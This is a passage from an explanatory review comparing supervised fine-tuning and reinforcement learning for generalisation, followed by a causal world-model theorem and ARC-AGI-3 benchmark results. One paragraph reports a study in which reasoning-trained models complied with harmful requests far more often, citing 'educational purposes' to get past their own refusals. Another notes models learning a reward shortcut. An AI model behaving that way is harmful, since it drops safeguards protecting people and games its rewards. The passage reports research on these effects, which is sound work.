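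RL achieved this only after initial SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped this step, the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer, and every RL run failed. Too much SFT was also harmful, because once the model had overfitted to the old rules, RL could not restore its performance under the new ones.

The RL model also practised correcting itself. In the card game it had up to five attempts at each hand, with a message from the checker after every failure. When the researchers varied this limit, ten attempts raised success under the new rule by 5.99 points, but a single attempt raised it by only 0.48. The model may therefore have partly learned how to use feedback. The SFT model still failed under the new rule even when its examples included mistakes and the checker's messages.

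### Staying close to the starting model

One explanation for RL's advantage is that the model trains on its own answers. RL can then only shift probability among answers that the model already gives, whereas SFT can pull it towards answers that it would almost never have written. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured the size of the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For old probabilities p and new ones q, one version of it is

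Σ q · log(q / p)

In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues had a model classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and accepted any even digit as the answer for an even one. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the model gives "4" a probability of 60 per cent, "8" 20 per cent, and odd digits the remaining 20. Dropping the odd digits and scaling up the rest gives "4" 75 per cent and "8" 25, a divergence of log 1.25, or 0.22, from the original model. If an SFT dataset labels every even digit "8", the model has to give "8" 100 per cent, a divergence of log 5, or 1.61. Both resulting models are always right, but the second has changed far more. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting one.

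They then trained a small language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used no penalty for moving away from the starting model. At equal performance on the new task, the RL models kept their scores on unrelated older tasks almost unchanged, while the SFT models lost much of theirs. Divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71 per cent in the language models.

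RL also differs from SFT in a second way, by pushing the model away from wrong answers. To separate the two causes, the researchers tried an algorithm that lets the model write answers, discards the wrong ones and trains it to copy the rest. This algorithm behaved like GRPO, while a method that trained on other models' answers, both right and wrong, behaved like SFT. Training on the model's own answers was therefore what protected its old abilities. SFT protected them as well as RL did when it used the answers of an RL-trained model, and in the digit experiment it caused less forgetting than RL when it used the labels closest to the starting model's own probabilities.

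In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the same difference inside the networks. They trained an auxiliary network to use one shared list of features to describe the internal activity of a starting model, its SFT version and its RL version. SFT quickly added many features that the other models hardly used, while RL changed fewer features and did so more gradually.

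Shi and colleagues next collected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the starting model did not, and found a small set of features that were more active in the RL model on all five tests. There were 50 such features in one model and 16 in another. Switching them off made the RL models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of these questions, and amplifying them in the starting models corrected 12 to 56 per cent. They conclude that the starting models already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it. These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because on questions selected this way any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the starting model's. The features had effects in the same directions on two further tests, which is better evidence.

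### Varied prompts and longer training

In an October 2025 reply, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argued that the training prompts were at fault. They used the same card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their SFT models also failed when the prompt renamed the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". To see why, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts with the new names but scored its moves by the old ones. It succeeded in 93 per cent of these puzzles. The model could still play, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

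This is a shortcut like the background in the cow and camel photographs. Lin and colleagues removed it by giving the commands new random names in every training example. They also tried examples with worked reasoning before the answer. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, usual commands | Commands renamed as letters | Larger grid and two boxes | Card game, face cards worth 11 to 13 |
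|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 73% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97% | 40% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 76% | 10% | 80% |

Varied prompts let the model handle new names, but it needed worked reasoning to handle harder puzzles or unfamiliar numbers. Combining the two beat RL on nearly every test. This result is limited because the researchers knew which part of the prompt would change and could vary exactly that part, and because the worked reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, a model they had first trained on the same tasks by RL.

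RL alone does not remove such shortcuts either. When Mishra and colleagues rewarded models on questions whose correct answer was always option A, some learned to choose A.

A second reply, in April 2026, concerned the length of training. For *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but only slightly better on some other tests and worse on others, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent on programming problems. On several tests, performance fell before it recovered, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that SFT does not transfer.

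Longer training helped only with good examples and a capable model. Training on short human-written solutions of uneven quality to the same problems lowered the programming score to 20.4 per cent, whereas training on long reasoning about a simple number game raised it to 43.8 per cent. The game contains no programming, which suggests that the model had learned habits such as checking its work and backing out of dead ends. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained almost nothing from the long mathematical reasoning, writing at length without reasoning better.

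Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They do not claim a general advantage for SFT, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to its settings.

### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

GRPO may use eight answers to a problem where SFT typically uses one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using the same number of answers per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve others, covering areas such as science, planning, common sense and Chinese examination questions. GRPO raised the average score on the mathematics benchmarks from 42.7 to 50.9 and on the other twelve from 33.8 to 43.8.

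SFT with one correct answer per problem roughly matched RL on mathematics but lagged on the other tests. The average score on the twelve tests was 34.9 when the answers came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and 38.7 when they came from the RL-trained model. A mixture with 70 per cent of the answers from the RL-trained model raised the average to 40.1.

Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT dataset to include as many correct answers as RL had found, about 39,000, and SFT came close to RL. They then added about 98,000 wrong answers, to match everything that RL had trained on. SFT has no way of marking an answer as wrong, so the model learned to imitate these too, but it still improved. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers may have helped because they often contain correct steps.

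| Training, with about 138,000 answers for SFT | Average on the twelve tests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 0.41 |
| RL | 43.8 | 0.43 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | 43.7 | 0.41 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 | 0.42 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 0.43 |

There is good evidence that SFT matched RL but only weak evidence that it beat RL. Its lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error, and the researchers trained each model only once. They also chose the winning mixture by its score on these same tests. With a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored 42.6 to RL's 42.5.

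The result still depended largely on RL, so it does not show that developers can do without it. In the best dataset for Qwen2.5-7B, nine in ten answers came from a model already trained with RL. Without that model's answers, SFT achieved 2.9 points of the 10-point gain, even with 138,000 examples from a stronger model. The experiment shows that SFT can copy what RL has found, as Shenfeld and colleagues had also reported. The SFT objective therefore does not itself prevent generalisation, but developers still need a way to produce the right examples.

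Hou and colleagues attribute the effect of more data to the range of solution methods it covers. They used a language model to label the methods in the answers and found 138, many of them rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used rare methods more often on other tests. When the amount of training was held equal, repeating a smaller set of answers gave lower scores. Ren and colleagues found that repetition worked better, with eight passes through 2,500 problems beating one pass through 20,000. Their examples contained very long reasoning, which may take several passes to learn.

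The accompanying theorem supports this explanation less than it seems to. It concerns a very small network and a problem with K correct answers, one for each method. It guarantees that SFT learns a method if that method makes up at least 1/log K of the examples. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so at most log K methods can meet this threshold, or four if K is 100. More data of the same kind does not change the shares.

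### How much of the gain is answer format

Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve tests, offers up to ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10 per cent. The untuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2 per cent, but after SFT with one Qwen3-14B answer per problem it scored 1.1. Lack of knowledge alone would not put a score so far below guessing, so the model was probably failing to state its choice in a form that the scoring program recognized, perhaps because the training problems had asked for the final answer in a box.

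RL gained 120 points in total across the twelve tests, about 106 of them on four: MMLU-Pro, its variant MMLU-Pro+, the planning test ACPBench and the mixed collection BIG-Bench Hard. The average gain was about 26 points on these four and about 2 points on the other eight. The SFT models here had one answer per problem.

| Training | The four tests | The other eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 42.6 |
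| RL | 42.6 | 44.3 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 22.3 | 41.2 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| SFT, 70% from the RL-trained model | 31.8 | 44.3 |

On the other eight tests, RL gained less than 2 points, and SFT on the mixed dataset did equally well with a single answer per problem. That tie is partly luck, because scores on the Chinese examination questions ranged from 28.2 to 53.8 across the SFT models. Format probably does not explain the whole gain on the four tests, since planning questions require reasoning. To separate the effects of format and reasoning, the researchers would have to count the responses without a recognizable answer and compare accuracy on the rest.

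Shi and colleagues' study of internal features may have the same problem. The untuned Qwen3-4B scored 20.1 per cent on a five-option test of common sense, about what guessing would give, and RL raised its score to 50.5 per cent. Features that make a model state its choice properly would also have helped on all five tests.

Answering in the required form is useful, and a model that stops doing so in a new setting has failed there. But a developer can often fix the form with a clearer prompt or a few examples, while neither will supply reasoning that the model lacks.

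### Learning something new and keeping what was there

The claim that RL generalises better than SFT combines two claims, that the model learns more that carries over to new situations and that it loses less of what it could already do. In the text version of Chu and colleagues' navigation task, the RL model scored 90.5 points higher than the SFT model under the new rule. RL had raised the starting model's score by 11 points and SFT had lowered it by 79.5, so most of the gap came from damage to an ability that the starting model already had. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-7B. Both methods greatly improved its mathematics, raising its score on one test from 40.0 per cent to 71.4 with RL and 69.2 with SFT. Its common-sense score fell from 77.6 per cent to 76.1 after RL, but to 30.1 after SFT.

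Closeness to the starting model explains this kind of result well, because a model that changes less has less opportunity to forget. It does not explain how a model learns to do something it could not do before, and RL is at a disadvantage there. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only 0.8 per cent of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups under GRPO. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, 57 per cent of groups contain a correct answer. SFT does not depend on the model finding a correct answer itself, since a person or a stronger model can supply one.

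SFT that teaches reasoning can also weaken other behaviour. Ren and colleagues found that after training on long mathematical reasoning, models complied with harmful requests much more often. The trained model used phrases such as "for educational purposes" to justify complying in 67.3 per cent of its responses to such requests, compared with 6.3 per cent before training. Training on the same problems and solutions without the long reasoning did much less damage. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for ways past obstacles and treated its own refusal as one.

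Developers often use the two methods one after the other. Lin and colleagues' models at first earned almost no reward in either game. The researchers therefore trained them for ten steps with SFT on worked reasoning, enough to learn the basic structure of the task, and then switched to RL.

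## Learned models that write and test their own rules

Fine-tuning changes a language model before it meets a new situation. A system can also work out the rules once it is in the situation by building a world model, an internal description of how an environment works that predicts the results of actions. People write these descriptions for symbolic programs, but language models can now write their own as computer programs and correct them when a prediction fails. A theorem from 2024 gives a reason to think that robust agents need some kind of world model.

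### A theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which does well under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and gives the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The product of these probabilities describes the undisturbed environment:

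P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Πᵢ P(vᵢ | direct causes of vᵢ)

The model also predicts the effects of interventions. Forcing a variable to a certain value removes that variable's factor from the product and leaves the others unchanged. Correlations alone are not enough to predict these effects. Damp air and weak pumps may occur together in the warehouse, but drying the air will help only if the dampness causes the weakness.

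The theorem concerns a single decision and measures the agent by its regret, here its shortfall from the best possible average score. It makes three main assumptions:

- The agent has low regret after any local intervention on the environment, and after any random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing it or adding a constant to it.
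- The best decision depends on how probable the different states of the environment are. Otherwise the agent could always do the same thing.
- The decision does not affect the environment in any way that matters for the score. Labelling a photograph meets this condition, but driving a car does not.

Richens and Everitt tell the agent which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so their result also applies to agents that cope without being told.

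If the agent's regret is zero, its decisions determine the causal model exactly for every variable that influences the score, including those the agent cannot observe. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments that have probability zero of arising by chance. If the regret is at most a small δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out a good decision after any such change.

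### Recovering the model from the agent's choices

The proof shows how an observer can extract the model by watching what the agent does. In the earlier parcel robot example, fast swings earn 10 points a minute with a strong pump and none with a weak one, while slow swings earn 6 with either. The observer knows these scores and wants to find out whether damp air weakens the pump.

1. The observer makes the air damp. The robot swings fast, so the pump must be weak less than 40 per cent of the time.
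2. The observer makes the pump weak. The robot swings slowly.
3. The observer announces a lottery, in which the first change happens with probability q and the second happens otherwise. The observer raises q from zero until the robot switches from slow to fast.

At the switching point, both swings earn the same on average. If p is the probability of a weak pump in damp air, then

q · 10 · (1 − p) = 6

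A switch at q = 0.75 means that p is 0.20. The observer repeats the test with dry air, and the robot switches at q = 0.625, which means that p is 0.04. Making the air damp raises the chance of a weak pump from 4 to 20 per cent, so damp air is a cause of weak pumps. The full proof extends this search for switching points to every variable that influences the score.

If the robot is imperfect, the observer can estimate p less precisely, and weak causal links are the first to become undetectable. If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.4 points, it may switch anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80 in damp air, so the observer can tell only that p is between 14 and 25 per cent. With a regret of up to 1 point, p could be anywhere from 4 to 31 per cent in damp air and from 0 to 18 per cent in dry air. These ranges overlap, so the observer can no longer tell whether dampness matters.

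### What the theorem leaves open

The third assumption excludes most robots and all games in which a move changes the board. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these cases, since they adopted the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper on these cases, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. The 2026 paper also describes a way to plan when the shift is unknown, by tracking the probability of each possible shift.

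The theorem also does not explain how an agent could learn the model. A large set of labelled photographs shows how often each combination of features and label occurs, but usually not which causes the other. If the training data cannot show the direction of cause, no training method can guarantee low regret under every shift. Data from varied environments or experiments may supply the missing evidence.

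The theorem shows that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model, but the agent doesn't have to store that model in a recognizable form. The model could be spread over millions of weights. Richens and Everitt give the example of a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data.

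Finally, the theorem requires robustness to a very large set of shifts, but not to some of the changes that caused trouble earlier, such as new kinds of object (like the cardboard tubes that no parcel rule mentioned) and changes in the goal. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still fail to cope with both.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can build a world model without being given the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 135 small games, each with at least six levels on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, click a cell and sometimes undo a move. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts. A language model is told only that it is playing a game and should win.

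The first level is an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics, so a rule that was good enough for one level may fail on the next. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. If the median person who finished a level needed h actions and the system needed a, the level scores

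(h / a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating people. Twice as many actions earn 25 per cent, and ten times as many would earn 1 per cent, although the test stops a run at five times the human figure. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that completes the first three at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent.

Most people would score less than 100 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The score counts only actions in the game, so a system can reason, run programs and simulate moves for as long as its budget allows. This favours systems with a good world model, because mistakes they make in the model don't lower their score.

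The foundation published 25 of the games and keeps two sets of 55 games private. The private games are harder and are designed to use different mechanics. The foundation runs the official tests of commercial models on one of the two private sets, called the semi-private set.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
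| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard test | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved | 99.9% |

The July results come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the September results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A reinforcement learning entry had won a trial competition in 2025. It trained a network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. It searched for solutions by exploring widely, which takes many actions.

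### How much a poor memory costs

The last two rows of the table describe the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The standard harness keeps the notes the model chooses to write in its replies. The other also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

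OpenAI investigated the effect after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent, and found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI did not publish the effect of each change separately.

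For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did almost equally well at every effort setting when its reasoning was preserved. When it was not, more effort helped a great deal, presumably because the model could then rebuild its understanding at each step. Oddly, the model did better in the standard column with no reasoning than with a little. This may have a similar cause, since a model that does not reason privately has to put its working into its reply, and the standard harness keeps replies.

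Much of the model's apparent inability to cope with new games was therefore a failure to retain what it had just learned. Even with both settings on, however, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games, so memory was not the whole problem.

ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness so that every company's model would face the same conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all of a company's customers, but thinks it may be unfair for different companies' models to use different settings. The preserved reasoning also makes runs harder to inspect, because it is hidden even from the testers, whereas anyone can read the notes that the standard harness keeps.

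### How earlier models kept false rules

A good memory helps little if what it stores is wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by two models that had scored below 0.5 per cent. AI programs compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and the organisers then checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but could not turn it into a rule for playing. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered by its sixth step that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container to the right side and then pour. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones. A game about combining keys was mistaken for Breakout, and others for Tetris or Frogger, after which the models wasted actions testing rules from the wrong game.

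Success could lead a model to keep a false rule. In a game about pushing shapes onto matching targets, Opus 4.7 solved the first level in 37 actions while working from the false rule that a click teleported its character. On the second level this rule, in effect a shortcut, became "click each target to fill it", and the model made no further progress. GPT-5.5 had the opposite weakness. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but kept considering other games, including Pong, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi, and never settled on a plan.

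### Writing the rules as a program

Several research groups have built harnesses that make a language model state its rules exactly and test them. *Schema* (2026), which is unrelated to the Schema Networks that learned Breakout, is a clear example. The approach works roughly as follows:

1. The model looks at the first frames and proposes objects and variables, such as a block, its position and the direction it faces.
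2. It proposes how each action changes them and writes these rules as a program.
3. The harness runs the program on all the actions taken so far and compares its predictions with what happened.
4. If the program passes, a search through simulated moves looks for a sequence that reaches the suspected goal, or for an action that would tell two possible rules apart.
5. The agent carries out the plan and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch it stops and revises the program.

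*Tycho* (2026), which describes a similar system, gives the form that such a program has to take. If s is the state of the game, a an action and o the picture on the screen, the program needs two functions:

next s = T(s, a), and o = R(s)

T contains the rules of the game and R draws the picture. The state can include things that are not visible, such as the number of keys a player holds.

The third step guards against a common bad repair. When a prediction fails, the easiest fix is a rule that fits the latest case, but that rule may not fit earlier ones. In an experiment without this check, a revision made *Schema*'s program better at predicting the current level but lowered its agreement with the recorded history from 97.7 to 65.2 per cent. With the check, the final programs reproduced 99.6 per cent of their history. Every rule that XCON's maintainers added could likewise break cases the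 system already handled.

A program can pass the check and still be wrong. Suppose pressing a key has moved a block one cell to the right three times, always over empty floor. The rules "the block moves right" and "the block moves right unless a wall is in the way" both fit the record. An agent can test which rule is right by pressing the key when the block is next to a wall, whereas a classifier with two equally good clues is limited to its training photographs.

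The loop also removes a limitation of MYCIN, which had a fixed vocabulary. When a new kind of object appears on level four, the model can add a variable for it. The result is close to the hybrids that Lenat and Marcus called for, because the program's exact predictions show where the language model guessed wrong.

GPT-6 Astra does much of this unprompted. In the standard harness, it filled its notes with its own compact notation for object positions, the effects of controls and the remaining steps. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several coloured arms and the order in which to extend and retract them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had translated games into algebra two months earlier.

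When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for finding paths, then others for combat and the guards' patrols, and one to compare its predictions with the screen. Without such tools, but with its reasoning preserved and effort at maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. But the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about 340 dollars a game, compared with about 13 dollars for a human tester.

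### How much the program adds

On the 25 public games, *Schema* raised the scores of four model configurations from 1.2–20.2 per cent to 86.1–99.2 per cent. The researchers also tested the system with one part removed at a time. The complete system scored 72.9, and a version that kept its rules in prose instead of code scored 58.8, so most of the benefit remained without runnable code.

Similar systems have had very uneven results on the same games. The figures below are self-reported and come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

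| System | How it uses its rules | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrodict | Rules must reproduce the recorded history before the agent spends more actions | 99.9% | $654 |
| baseline1 | Writes and checks a Python model of the game, then plans with it | 99.0% | $400 |
| OPINE-World | One agent plays while another rewrites and attacks the model | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| DreamTeam | Six specialized agents share one executable model | 38.1% | $18,000 |
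| Polyphony | Keeps checked rules for each game in Python files | 19.8% | $115 |

The systems use different language models, so the table doesn't show which design is best. The results do show that a system can write and check rules and still fail, because its model has to produce the right rule before a check can confirm it.

Better models have also reduced the need for an explicit program. *Tycho* reports that four current models reach the maximum score on the public games under every approach tested, including plain reasoning with no program. However, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models write a program on their own and use 2 to 6 per cent fewer actions with it. Claude models write one only when the harness schedules the work, and then use 6 to 14 per cent fewer actions, at about three times the cost. A language model can evidently keep a world model within its reasoning, as the theorem would allow.

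High scores on the public games are weak evidence about new environments, since developers can study those games while they design a harness. In the ARC Prize Foundation's early tests, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation therefore does not accept public scores as a measure of progress. Astra's 99.9 per cent on the semi-private games is much stronger evidence, because its developers could not see those games and the harness contained nothing specific to them.

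Hand-written rules are still a useful addition to learned models, but they keep their usual weakness. ARC Prize's announcement of the first milestone prize describes an entry in the 2026 competition that prioritises clicking small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons. If clicking one kind of object never changes anything, the entry ignores that kind for the rest of the level. This saves actions, but it would fail in a level where an object starts to respond only after the player has moved something else.

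### Symbolic search on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark's predecessors, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden transformation, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. These puzzles involve no exploration. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, used brute-force search instead of learning. It tried combinations of operations that people had written, and solved about 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles. The number of combinations grows quickly with their length, and 100 operations can form 100 million sequences of four. The search also fails if the library lacks an operation that the puzzle needs.

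Learning methods later scored much higher on the same benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a method that trains a model further during the test reached 53.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in the 2024 competition. The earlier result is four years older, so the gap between the two is only a rough guide to how much learning contributed. ARC-AGI-2 requires more steps of reasoning, and scores on it were lower at first. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner among 1,455 teams scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. The winning team trained a small language model on artificial puzzles and then trained it further during the test.

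Language models that write programs are not limited to a fixed library of operations, because they can propose any operation that a programming language can express. In September 2025, one such system scored 26.0 per cent on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, while a system that refined instructions in plain English scored 29.4 per cent at almost eight times the cost. The English instructions did slightly better than code, unlike in *Schema*'s experiment. A program can run a rule thousands of times, but this is less of an advantage on a grid puzzle, which needs only one answer.

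By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent on the semi-private set. Part of the progress since 2025 may come from models' familiarity with the format. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt did not mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning used the right colours. The foundation concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data, which was one reason it made ARC-AGI-3's private games so different from the public ones.

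### Worlds that follow their rules exactly

ARC Prize warns that ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic and closed-ended and do not represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. These features make it much easier to write and test rules. A single failed prediction proves that a program is wrong, and a program that reproduces the whole history can support a long plan. Mistakes also do little harm, since a wrong move uses up an action but causes no real-world damage.

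In the warehouse, a failed prediction is harder to interpret. Suppose one rule implies that a grip holds 95 per cent of parcels and a rival rule implies 80 per cent. A dropped parcel is four times as likely under the second rule but possible under both, so the robot has to collect many results before it can choose between them. Its program would have to predict probabilities, and the test would have to measure how well those probabilities fit the results. A test that required an exact match would reject even the correct rule the first time a parcel unexpectedly dropped.
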